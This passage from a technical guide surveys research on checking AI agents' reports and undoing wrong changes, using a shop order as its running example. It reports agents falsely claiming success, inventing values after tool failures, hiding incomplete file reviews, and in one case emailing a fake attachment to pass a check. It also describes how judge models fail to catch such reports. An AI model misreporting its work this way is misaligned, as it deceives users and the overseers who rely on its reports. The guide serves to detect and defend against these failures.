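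Longer runs are harder to judge. For *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) had people record pairs of similar computer tasks, with a median of 121 steps per item. The researchers then swapped the instructions within each pair, so that a recording showed competent work on the wrong request. GPT-5.5 was the best judge on the harder items, accepting 72% of the correct recordings and rejecting 90% of the wrong ones. Another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, called 98.9% of the recordings successful when it judged them without seeing the instructions, so the fact that a run looks orderly is almost no evidence that it did what was asked.

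The main judges identified unwanted side effects less often than any other type of error. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, accepted a recording in which a project update went to a channel for all staff instead of the intended one. Newer models may judge better, but they can't detect a change on a page that nobody opened. To find a new default address, for example, the software has to visit the customer's account page as well as the order.

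Agents that see only images also misjudge their own results. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents in simulated homes. In one type of task, they had to report whether an object was on or off, or open or closed. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended with a correct report in 90.4% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 in 72.0%. In another experiment, telling agents whether each action had worked helped them complete more tasks, but it improved final judgments only in models whose reports already tended to match what they had achieved.

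### Why the software has to stop the run

Models that are shown evidence of an error often don't act on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs in November 2026 and found evidence against the error in 72% of them. In 88% of those, agents had the evidence but didn't use it. They never mentioned it in 41 runs, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

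An agent, a tool or a checker flagged something in 29 runs, and there was some response in 34, usually a retry or a new plan, but none of these responses completely removed the wrong information. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept relying on the false information, and the same problem returned in another form.

These figures have serious limits. Claude annotated the logs, with a separate instance for each run, and nobody has measured how far human annotators would agree. A partial check is possible for the 88 runs from Who&When, a collection of failed question-answering runs in which people had marked the decisive mistake. Claude placed the start of the error within one step of their mark in 59% of cases. The other seven runs come from MAD, a small mixed collection that includes programming tasks. All the tasks ran in sandboxes, so the rates may not apply to agents that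 edit orders.

The sample also contains only failed runs, so it leaves out any in which an agent noticed contrary evidence, corrected itself and finished the task. The 88% therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents in general ignore such evidence.

But other work also describes agents acting without the evidence they needed or against evidence they had noticed. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), agents sometimes acted even when the information that would have justified the action was withheld. They reacted more strongly when the person making the request contradicted them than when the information was missing. In a case from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol inherited notes with a mistaken instruction to point some file references at outdated copies. The agent stated the evidence that the copies were outdated, then redirected the references to them.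 *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes an agent that noticed a conflict between its proposed molecule and the measurements but kept the molecule as its answer.

Ordinary code should therefore use the comparison of *E* and *O* to control what happens next. For order 1043, the payment system and the warehouse wait until the two lists match. If the software can't read part of the state, it treats the result as unknown and keeps them waiting.

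The decision to stop has to be saved in permanent storage, because another process may pick up the order later. When Zhang and colleagues removed the saved decision from EffectMatch, a dependent action went ahead in all 20 test runs despite an earlier mismatch. With the saved decision, EffectMatch blocked the action in all 20 runs.

The shop can still send the list of differences to the model and let it try to repair the order. The software then reads the order again and releases it only if the new comparison finds no differences. After a second failure, an employee should receive the order and the list of differences.

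## Checking the model's report of what it did

The comparison of expected and observed changes can hold back a wrong order, but the customer sees only the model's message, so the shop has to check that too. The message can be wrong in four main ways:

| Misreport | What happened | What the model tells the customer |
|---|---|---|
| False success | The address change failed. | "Your order is now going to your office." |
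| Fabricated value | The lookup of the delivery date returned no date. | "It will arrive on Thursday." |
| Omission | The lamp is off, but the address change failed. | "I've taken the lamp off." |
| Claim beyond the evidence | The model read one of the customer's three open orders. | "None of your other orders contains a lamp." |

The last claim may be true, but the model has no basis for it. The omission doesn't make any sentence in the message false, so the software can find it only by comparing the message with what the customer asked for.

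Checking for these errors also requires different evidence. In HINTBench, Wang and colleagues classify an invented hotel address as a factual error. They classify a claim that an email was sent, when the email tool returned a failure, as an error about state. The agent's own log is enough to disprove the claim about the email, but finding the right address takes another lookup.

### False success

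*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. The runs came from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. A program had already compared each final state with the correct one and found 1,730 failures. Advani searched the agent's last message in each failed run for phrases such as "successfully" and "I'm unable to". The agent claimed success in 616 of these runs and admitted failure or handed the customer over in 753. The other 361 were unclear. A human check of 200 runs agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

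False success made up 45% of the failures in the airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated user could also check the state. The user's ability to check may have discouraged false claims, or exposed failures before the agent's last message. But telecom was the only domain with this feature and had just 15 false successes, so Advani treats the explanation as a hypothesis. The share of failures that were false successes also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model often reasoned about why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

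Advani found the same problem in AppWorld, where agents write "success" or "fail" in a status field when they finish, so the labels don't depend on wording. Of 1,879 failed runs with a status, agents reported "success" in 1,425 (75.8%). The agents ran on models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so this number is weak evidence about current models.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine mostly newer models on 477 AppWorld tasks with added pressure, such as a conflicting order from a project owner, a damaged file or a limit on searches. A model judged whether each run contained a misleading report that the agent didn't later correct. The rate was 24.84% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.73% for GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Opus 5 had none in 472 judged runs. These are shares of all judged runs, not only of failures, so they can't be compared directly with Advani's.

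In one AgentDecept task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted all the eligible email threads. In another, an agent had to forward a return label but couldn't read the attachment. It created a text file with the label's filename, emailed that instead and reported that it had sent the printable label. An agent that told the user about the problem got a lower task-completion score. The agent that made the false report would pass a test that only checks for an email with the right attachment name.

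### Unfinished work

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a benchmark of five tasks in which an agent reviews a collection of files, for example to find security problems in a billing service. All the tasks were feasible, the files fitted into every model's context, and the prompt asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review. The researchers tested 12 models in a total of 1,140 runs.

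Ordinary code checked which files each agent had opened. It counted a file as covered if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, 67.9% of the runs were incomplete. A judge model then compared the agent's reply and saved report with the list of covered files.

| Report after an incomplete review | Runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|
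| Falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Didn't mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

The reports in the first two groups, 80.4% of the incomplete runs, were misleading. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs and mentioned the gap in the other 25. Grok-4.6 made this false claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, but in another 54 it didn't mention the gap. A check that looks only for false statements would make Grok-4.6 appear far more honest than it was.

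The false claims also hid defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had covered every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed more (76.8%), but their users knew the review was incomplete.

In a further experiment with six of the models, requiring agents to delegate work to other agents increased coverage. But when the review was still incomplete, 83 to 100% of the reports were misleading, depending on the model.

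Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler file collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly against Claude Opus. The rates therefore don't apply to agents in general. Claude Opus 5 produced no misleading reports in AgentDecept but 36 in 100 runs on these tasks, so a developer can't infer a model's honesty on one kind of work from its honesty on another.

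### Values that no tool returned

A model that calls a tool to get a value and doesn't get one may invent it. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions such as the balance of a fictional bank account. The model had to call a tool, which always returned something unusable. The main results cover 688 questions that the tool was supposed to be able to answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash received each question with a prompt that told it to base its answer on the returned value.

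The model answered dishonestly in 14.10% of cases. Almost all of these answers gave a value without a warning, either invented or copied from the unusable result. In the few others, the model refused but gave a false reason, such as not being allowed to access balances. The rate depended mainly on how the tool reported the problem:

| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| Status "error" (server error or timeout) | 0% |
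| Status "ok", value redacted | 45.3% |
| Status "ok", value corrupted | 23.3% |
| Status "ok", value out of date or unavailable | 18.6% |
| Status "ok", needed field missing | 14.0% |
| Status "ok", no data | 8.1% |
| Status "ok", result cut off | 3.5% |

The shop's software could therefore check each result before passing it to the model, and replace an "ok" with an error if the delivery date is empty or redacted. Sethi and colleagues propose this remedy but haven't tested it.

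The researchers also tested a prompt that told the model to begin its answer with `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`, and to choose "FAILED" if the tool hadn't returned a usable value. The rate of dishonest answers fell to 0.87%. Prompts that told the model to check the result, but didn't ask for a status, reduced the rate only to 4.51% and 6.54%. Adding this instruction to the standard prompt of CrewAI, a framework for building agents, reduced the rate from 28.29% to 6.09% on a held-out set of questions.

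Software can read the status line and stop the answer. More than 99% of the answers marked "FAILED" honestly reported the failure, while almost half of the answers without the line contained a fabrication. But every tool call in the benchmark failed, so the results don't show how often the line would make a model reject a good value. A shop should test that before relying on the line. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also an older, small model. Three other models showed effects in the same direction in a smaller comparison, but none was a current frontier model.

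### Claims that go beyond the evidence

Coding agents often do real work and then claim more than it achieved. For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues sampled 435 work reports from real sessions that developers had chosen to share. One author compared every report with the record of the session, and another verified the result. They counted a claim as unfaithful if it contradicted the record or went beyond what the record established. They found at least one such claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and three or more in 57.

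Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69.3% overstated success. In two cases, the agent had real evidence, but it didn't support what the agent reported. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong branch, so the changes never reached the request they were meant for. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version.

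Dealing with such a claim took a median of three further messages from the user and about six minutes of recorded agent activity. The sample contains only errors that a user noticed. Similarly, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reports that, in a study of 20,574 coding sessions, most visible corrections of problems required the user to step in.

Users can't be relied on to notice false reports. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 6,623 descriptions of agent failures from Reddit. Misrepresentation accounted for 17.3% of them, including 10.3% in which an agent reported an action it hadn't taken. People post about what annoys them, so these percentages don't estimate how often agents misrepresent their work. In a survey of 73 experienced users, participants expected the failures they considered more serious to be harder to notice. They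 usually responded to misrepresentation by checking the agent's work by hand.

### What a judge needs to see

Another model could check the reports instead, but the evidence on how well this works seems contradictory. Advani's judge models hardly did better than guessing, while Yang and colleagues' FaithDetector found most of the unfaithful claims.

Advani measured the judges by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. On tau2-bench, the best of five judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 0.640. Simple classifiers that weigh words and pairs of words reached 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks they hadn't seen in training. They took about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge.

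Yang and colleagues used macro-F1, which averages the F1 for faithful claims and the F1 for unfaithful ones. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. FaithDetector scored 93.06%. It found 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.93% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

| | Judges in Advani | FaithDetector in Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge saw | The conversation and tool results, but not the database | The report and the earlier record of the session |
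| Question | Did the agent complete the user's task? | Which claims does the record contradict or fail to support? |
| Ground truth | A program's check of the final state | Two people's comparison of the report with the record |
| Judge model | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 or o3-mini | GPT-6 Astra |
| Best result | AUROC 0.640 | Macro-F1 93.06% |

Both results can be right because the two tasks are very different. If an agent cancels the wrong flight but accurately reports which one it cancelled, Advani's judge has to detect that the customer needed a different flight, while FaithDetector only has to confirm that the agent cancelled the flight named in the report. FaithDetector would correctly call that claim faithful. The people who labelled the coding reports also used the same kind of record as the detector, and the test left out claims that the record couldn't confirm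 or refute.

The choice of model also affects the score. GPT-6 Astra still scored 80.42% when given the same reports and records but only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. The more detailed instructions, based on the types of error in the 339 claims, added almost 13 points.

Missing information alone doesn't explain the judges' poor performance. When Advani gave them the task's full specification, including the expected actions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still scored only 0.632. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages. They may also have lacked details from the tool results. In the appendix, Advani describes transcripts with each result cut to 300 characters, but it isn't clear whether the judges received these versions. Repeating the test with a current model and complete results would show which explanation is right.

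In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) removed one of these differences by running several checking systems on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The systems judged 2,586 requirements from 100 personal-assistant tasks, and people had labelled which requirements the agent had met. A system that read only the agent's response had an F1 of 0.65 for finding unmet requirements. One that could inspect the final state scored 0.92. The researchers' own system, Sauron, checks claims against both the state and the log, and it scored 0.96. Another system with access to both scored only 0.52, so a checking system also has to use its access well.

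### Few false reports, many false alarms

Word-based classifiers are fast and need no access to the application, but they learn the vocabulary of the business they are trained on. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new business, the simplest classifier's AUROC rose back to between 0.79 and 0.83.

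Advani also reports that, when each flagged 10% of the runs, a classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found only 13%. This comparison is unfair because the published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs but about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of the runs finds only 22% of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on this share, so the problem doesn't affect the classifier's advantage in AUROC.

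The share of false reports also determines how useful an alarm is. On tau2-bench, 616 runs were false successes and 8,146 were true ones, so about 7% of the claimed successes were false. Imagine a shop with 10,000 claimed successes and the same share, and a detector that catches 60% of the false ones but also flags 10% of the rest:

| | False successes | True successes |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 703 | 9,297 |
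| Flagged | 422 | 930 |
| Not flagged | 281 | 8,367 |

The detector raises 1,352 alarms, and only 422 of them, or 31%, are right. An employee would have to check about three orders to find one false report, and 281 customers would still receive a false message. In general, if *π* is the share of false successes, *r* the share of them that the detector catches and *f* the share of true successes that it wrongly flags, the share of correct alarms is:

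*πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

If the model improves and only 1% of its claims are false, only 6% of the same detector's alarms are correct. Reducing *f* helps much more than catching a few more false reports. On a separate set of planted faults, Sauron caught 97% and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean runs. With those rates and the example's original share of false claims, 79% of the alarms would be correct, although real errors may be harder to find than planted ones.

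A shop that can read its own database should check the model's report against it instead of guessing from the wording whether the report is true. A classifier can still be useful where nobody can read the application's state, for example to decide which conversations an employee reviews first.

### Checking a message claim by claim

Suppose the customer had already paid for order 1043, and the model writes: "I've taken the lamp off, so your total is $32, and the order is going to your office. Your $40 refund has been issued. None of your other orders contains a lamp." The software can check this message in four steps:

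1. It splits the message into separate claims. A model can do this, because the next steps don't depend on its judgement of whether they are true.
2. It links each claim to a particular log entry or state reading.
3. It compares the claim with that evidence and marks it as supported, contradicted or undecided.
4. It goes through everything the customer asked for and everything that changed, and adds anything important that the message leaves out.

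For this message, the result might be:

| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp is off the order. | The order has no line for a lamp. | Supported |
| The total is $32. | The total field is 32. | Supported |
| The order is going to the office. | The address field is "home". | Contradicted |
| The refund has been issued. | The payment service lists the refund as pending. | Contradicted |
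| No other order contains a lamp. | The log shows that the model read only order 1043. | Undecided |

Sauron works in a similar way. Each claim comes with a type of evidence and the exact place to find it. If the software can't retrieve the evidence, it rejects the claim. Code compares exact values such as totals. Claims that need interpretation go to a separate model call, which receives only the claim and the cited passage, so the first model's reasoning can't influence it.

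The evidence has to be about the right object at the right time. The agent that reported "deployed and healthy" overlooked this. For the address, the right evidence is a reading of order 1043 taken after the last write, not the log entry for `set_address`.

The agent's log can be incomplete too. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an agent's signed log listed three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway had recorded four from the same account. The signature proved only that nobody had altered the log. Since other people could use the account, the records didn't show whether the agent had sent the fourth email. The shop should check a refund in the payment service's records rather than rely on the agent's log.

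A strict checker can also reject true claims. In one coding session, an agent reported that installing a package had created a particular file. The file hadn't existed before, and the installation had succeeded, which normally creates the file. FaithDetector still flagged the claim because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. In the shop, a quick check of the current state can show whether such a claim is true without involving the customer.

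The shop can test the whole procedure by making some requests impossible to complete. The annotation method in *MCAIR* (2026) does this by withholding a necessary tool or supplying an invalid source. The testers then know that the task can't have been completed as requested, and only have to check whether the model's report includes this fact.

### Writing the report from the record

For common changes, the model doesn't need to write the important sentences at all. Ordinary code can choose them from the record:

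| Record | Sentence shown to the customer |
|---|---|
| Refund status "pending" | "We've requested a refund of $40." |
| Refund status "completed" | "We've issued your refund of $40." |
| Refund status "failed" | "We couldn't refund the $40. An employee will look into it." |
| No reply from the payment service | "We don't know yet whether your refund went through." |

The code also fills in the amount, so the model can't get it wrong. For the failed address change, the code would add "Your order is still going to your home, 8 Elm Road." The third sentence in the table is a promise that an employee will act, so the same code should create a task for that employee.

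The model can still write the greeting and answer questions, but it might repeat "your refund has been issued" in that text. The shop should therefore show the generated sentences in a separate box and check the model's own text for claims about orders and payments before sending it. If the evidence contradicts a claim or doesn't settle it, the software can delete the claim or give the model the evidence and ask it to rewrite the message.

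Fixed sentences work less well for open-ended tasks such as reviewing files, but code can still report which files the agent opened. After an incomplete review, the code could put "The agent opened 31 of 40 files" and the names of the other nine above the model's text. The count wouldn't prove that the agent read those 31 files carefully. In OverclaimBench, the agent read less than half of the lines in 17.8% of the runs that covered every file.

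Yang and colleagues recommend that reports state what the agent checked, under which conditions, and what remains unresolved. They also warn against rewarding a model only for avoiding false claims, because it could then leave real progress out of its reports. A message such as "I've made some changes to your order" contains nothing false, but the customer wouldn't know where the parcel is going.

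## Undoing a wrong change

An error in order 1043 may come to light only after other people have worked on the order. The shop then has to remove the wrong change without losing the right ones, and keep the agent from making the same mistake again. In this example, an employee edits the order after the agent:

| Time | Event | Items | Total | Address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The software saves a snapshot. | 2 mugs, lamp, poster | $72 | home |
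| 10:01 | The agent changes the address but removes the poster instead of the lamp. | 2 mugs, lamp | $64 | office |
| 10:20 | An employee adds a mug that the customer ordered by phone. | 3 mugs, lamp | $76 | office |
| 10:40 | The customer asks where the poster is. | 3 mugs, lamp | $76 | office |

The order should now contain three mugs and the poster, cost $44 and go to the office.

### Four ways back

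Restoring the 10:00 snapshot brings back the poster, but it also erases the employee's edit and changes the delivery address back to the home address. If the snapshot covers the whole database, restoring it also deletes every order placed since 10:00. Restoring only order 1043 protects the other orders but still loses the third mug. Snapshots work best when nobody else has changed the data since the snapshot was taken, or when the damage is so wide that losing a few edits matters less, for example after an agent has emptied a whole table.

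Neon, which supplies databases to the coding platform Replit, provides snapshots without making full copies. It stores every change and can create a working database as it stood at a past moment. It typically keeps up to seven days of history, so a poster reported missing eight days after it disappeared usually can't be recovered this way.

Developers also need to know what a snapshot includes. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a checkpoint contains the project's files, the conversation with the agent and the database, but a rollback restores the database only if the user selects it. The production database, which holds the live data, has a separate restore procedure that doesn't restore the application's code. A user who restores only the database may therefore run new code that needs a field the old data doesn't have.

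The software can store an inverse for each operation instead of going back to an earlier state. For the removed poster, the inverse is "add 1 poster at $8". Running it at 10:40 puts the poster back without changing the third mug or the office address. Restoring the old total of $72 would make the order wrong again, because three mugs, a lamp and a poster cost $84. Adding $8 to the current total or recalculating it from the order lines gives the right result.

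*NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to files. NaSh is a design for a shell, a program that runs commands, in which a language model writes the commands from a user's description. Each command changes the real files immediately, and NaSh moves the old versions into a separate layer. To undo a command, it restores the old versions of all the files or only those the user picks. Users may notice a mistake late because they don't follow every command the model writes. NaSh can keep the old versions until disk space runs out and then delete the oldest, after which those commands can't be undone.

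The software can also rebuild the order from a log and leave out the bad step. *Reflections on Undo* describes an influential model by Archer, Conway and Schneider, in which the state depends only on a list of active commands. Undoing a command takes it off the list. For order 1043, the software would start from the 10:00 snapshot, skip the removal of the poster and rerun the other changes. It could also replace the wrong removal with the correct one and arrive at $44 directly.

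Replaying works only if the log is complete and records operations rather than results. "Add one mug" is still correct after the poster is restored, but "set the total to $76" isn't. The software has to rerun the recorded tool calls without calling the model again, because the model's output might differ. It also has to disconnect the payment service and the email system during the replay, or it will charge and email the customer twice.

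The fourth way is to let the agent edit a working copy, which the software promotes to the live application only after approval. If a check finds the missing poster at 10:02, the software discards the copy, and the live order never changes. But nobody else can see or use the agent's work until the software promotes it. Gyawali and colleagues rejected this method for NaSh partly for that reason, and partly because a copy can't be undone after promotion. Stacking many unapproved copies also slows down every file access.

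Promoting a copy is difficult if the live data has changed since the copy was made. If the shop replaced the whole order with an approved copy from 10:01, the order would lose the employee's mug. Neon, which sells a product for this problem, writes, "Code merges cleanly because files are text, databases do not." The shop can avoid most of this difficulty by running the patch's tests against the live order and then promoting the patch instead of the copy.

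| Way back | Cost | What it loses | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Storage, and a pause while the software restores it | Everything written since | Wide damage, or data that nobody else has changed |
| Stored inverse | The old data for every write | Nothing directly, but later changes may no longer fit | A small error that somebody finds late |
| Replay without the bad step | A complete log and the time to rerun it | Anything the log doesn't contain | Applications that already store every change as an operation |
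| Working copy | A delay before others see the change, and sometimes a merge | The chance to undo after promotion | Changes that can wait for approval |

A shop needs more than one of these methods. It could use a working copy until the customer approves the change, keep inverses for the weeks when customers might complain, and take snapshots in case an agent destroys the database.

### When later changes depend on the wrong one

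Most editors offer linear undo. Berlage (1994) points out in *A selective undo mechanism for graphical user interfaces based on command objects* that a user of such an editor can't undo one command without also undoing everything after it. Selective undo cancels only the one command, but an earlier action may make no sense in the current state.

In the shop, this could happen with an order's packaging. At 10:25 another employee looks at order 1043, sees three mugs and a lamp but no poster, and changes the packaging from a long parcel to a small box. At 10:40 the software undoes the removal of the poster. The items and the total are right, but the poster doesn't fit in the box. No two people changed the same field, and every operation succeeded.

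Gyawali and colleagues give a similar example from software installation. One command installs a package, and a later command installs a second package that needs the first. Undoing only the first command leaves the second package without the one it needs. If a later command has changed the same file, NaSh could detect the conflict from the file's version number and ask the user what to do. To detect the package problem, NaSh would have to trace every file that each command reads, and the applications would have to supply hints about their dependencies.

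A shop is in a better position, because its developers can declare what each step reads and writes, as they do in PatchOptic. Let *x* be the change to undo and *y* any later change, with *W* and *R* again standing for the paths written and read. The software can undo *x* on its own if this holds for every *y*:

*W_x* ∩ (*R_y* ∪ *W_y*) = ∅

A later change passes this test if it has not read or written anything that the undo will alter. The third mug passes if the lines have stable keys and code calculates the total, because the mug is on a different line from the poster. The small box fails, because the employee chose it after reading the list of items. The software should then show the change to the poster and the choice of box to an employee, who can restore the poster and pick a longer parcel.

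The test will raise false alarms because the software has to treat every field the page showed an employee as read, even if only one of twenty influenced the decision. After the undo, the software should also check invariants, such as a weight limit for the parcel.

### Holding back a whole task

Undoing becomes much easier if nothing has taken effect yet. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, extend the working copy to everything an agent does in one task, including messages and requests to other services. With Cordon, the customer's request would go like this:

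1. The agent calls the tool that removes the lamp. Cordon intercepts the call and applies it to shadow state, a copy that only this task can see. If the agent reads the order again, it gets the changed copy.
2. The agent requests a $40 refund and writes an email to the customer. Cordon puts both in an outbox and doesn't send them yet. Each entry contains the recipient, the content and an idempotency key.
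3. Cordon records which earlier results each step used. For example, the refund amount came from the lamp's price.
4. When the agent has finished, Cordon checks the changes, the outbox, the recorded connections and the agent's permissions together.
5. If the task passes, Cordon commits the changes and releases the outbox. If it fails, Cordon discards both.

The check covers the whole task because some errors are visible only when the steps are viewed together. In the paper's main example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a Slack message to colleagues. Reading logs and notifying colleagues are both normal, but together they could send the secret to people who shouldn't have it. In another example, a cleanup command stays inside its permitted folder but would delete far more files than the policy allows.

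Chen and colleagues tested 45 workflows with such risks. Without protection, the agent broke the policy in all 45. Methods modelled on existing defences prevented 14 of the violations, and Cordon prevented all 45. The researchers built the workflows themselves and used the same kinds of rule to define violations and to detect them, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. Cordon's rules cover secrets, permissions and mass deletions, so the shop would have to add its own, such as "the refund equals the price of the removed items".

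A separate experiment compared Cordon's rollback with commands from Git, the standard tool for managing versions of code. The researchers prepared five sequences in which an agent makes a bad change to files, and ran 15 trials in total without calling a model. After each rollback, a program checked whether the work could continue.

| Method | Median time for the rollback | Median time for the whole recovery | Differences left (median) | Work could continue |
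|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 178.95 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 100.12 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 100.38 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 111.47 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

The first two Git commands left behind files that Git wasn't tracking. Adding the "clean" command removed these files, but in one of the sequences Git still didn't restore the changed file permissions. The speed matters less than these failures. The 4.17 milliseconds cover only the rollback step. The whole recovery, which also includes running the bad step and checking that work can continue, took longer with Cordon than with Git. All these times are negligible next to a single call to a model.

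The test was small, with only five prepared sequences, and it involved only files. A shop would need the equivalent of shadow state for its database. Cordon also can't roll back changes that a plugin makes without going through it. If the computer crashes partway through a command, Cordon flags the command for manual review because it can't determine how far the command got.

Cordon's checks lengthened the average task from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when every risky workflow required approval and received it. On two sets of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

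The biggest gap for order 1043 is that Cordon's protection ends with the commit. If the removal of the poster passes validation at 10:02, shadow state can no longer undo it when the customer complains at 10:40. The shop then needs an inverse operation or a log, and a compensating action for any email already sent.

### What the agent should remember

After the shop rolls order 1043 back to 10:00, the agent's conversation still contains a tool result showing the order without a poster. If the agent relies on that result and adds a poster, the order will have two. The agent may also skip the address change because the conversation shows it as done, although the rollback has set the address back to "home". The software therefore has to return the conversation to the same moment as the order. In 35 of the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, restoring the agent's own state would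 have been enough.

After a complete return, the agent has the same conversation and the same order as when it removed the poster, so it may well remove the poster again. It needs a note about what went wrong.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, combine the three parts. Before each decision by the model, AgentRewind saves a checkpoint

*dₜ* = (*cₜ*, *sₜ*)

where *cₜ* is the agent's context, meaning the conversation and tool results, and *sₜ* is the state of the files. When the agent concludes that it's stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about the failed attempt. AgentRewind restores the context and the files, adds the note, and lets the agent continue from there.

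The researchers tested it on MettleBench, a benchmark of 82 long engineering tasks that they built from existing ones. Each task has between 5 and 12 requirements. When an agent submits its work, a program reports the first requirement that it hasn't met, and the run ends after five consecutive failures on the same one. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks when it simply continued after each failure, and 87.8% with AgentRewind. Removing one part at a time shows how much the parts depend on each other:

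| What happens after a failure | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Restore files and context, add the note | 87.8% |
| Restore files, add the note, keep the old context | 65.9% |
| Restore nothing and continue | 62.2% |
| Restore files and context, without a note | 51.2% |
| Restore context, add the note, leave the files as they are | 43.9% |

Two of the incomplete versions did worse than not rewinding at all. When an agent's context is older than its files, the context has no record of the agent's latest changes, so the agent has to work around damage without information about its cause. If a shop can restore only the order or the conversation, it seems safer to restore the order and keep the conversation, with a clear message that the order has changed.

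Returning to an earlier state can work better than repairing the damage. In one task, an agent had to fix a software library and then use it to produce a catalogue of image files, six of which were deliberately damaged and had to stay that way. The agent ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images. When it continued from there, it made new damaged files, but they weren't identical to the originals, so it failed. A second agent started over after each failure, with notes from earlier attempts. Each restart restored the six files but discarded the finished library repairs, and none of the 26 restarts met every requirement. An agent using AgentRewind returned to just before the catalogue step, kept the library repairs and completed the task.

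The gains depend on the tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers built, AgentRewind completed 83.1% of tasks, compared with 78.7% for continuing and 70.8% for starting over. Its gain of 4.4 percentage points over continuing is much smaller than the 25.6 points on MettleBench, where many operations destroy data and later requirements depend on that data. The researchers also took 50 failed runs and gave each agent another chance from the same point. Continuing rescued 8% of them and AgentRewind rescued 30%, so most still failed even with rewinding.

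In all these tests, the agent learned from a program that its work was wrong. A shop has that signal only if it compares the expected and observed changes or a customer complains. AgentRewind also restores only files in the agent's workspace. If the agent has sent an email, the note has to include that fact, because the restored conversation won't.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, look more closely at what belongs in the note. Their method, rollback-induced reflection, divides it into four parts. If the agent removed the poster because it counted the lines from one while the software counts from zero, the note could look like this:

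| Part | Content for order 1043 |
|---|---|
| Goal | Remove the lamp and send the order to the office. |
| Facts about the environment | The software counts lines from zero. |
| Earlier attempts | The first attempt changed the address, then removed the poster. |
| Reason for the last failure | The agent used `/lines/2` for the lamp, which is at `/lines/1`. |

The note leaves out every claim about the current state, such as "the total is $64" or "the address is the office", because the rollback may have made it false. It mentions the change of address only as something that happened in an earlier attempt. The agent should also look up the position `/lines/1` again, since an employee may have edited the order. Yu and colleagues likewise treat observations that depended on undone actions as needing verification.

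In their method, the agent can request a rollback, but a second call to the model reviews the run and decides. Reviews also take place at intervals, in case the agent misses its own mistake. If a review approves a rollback, the software looks for the latest checkpoint at which the cause of the failure is absent. For order 1043, that checkpoint is after the change of address and before the removal of the poster, so the agent keeps the address change, which was correct.

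Yu and colleagues tested the method on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and questions that require tools. These are the average success rates:

| Model | No recovery method | Best competing recovery method | Rollback-induced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 39.20% | 43.91% | 47.00% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.86% | 58.06% | 69.43% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.91% | 73.50% | 76.54% |

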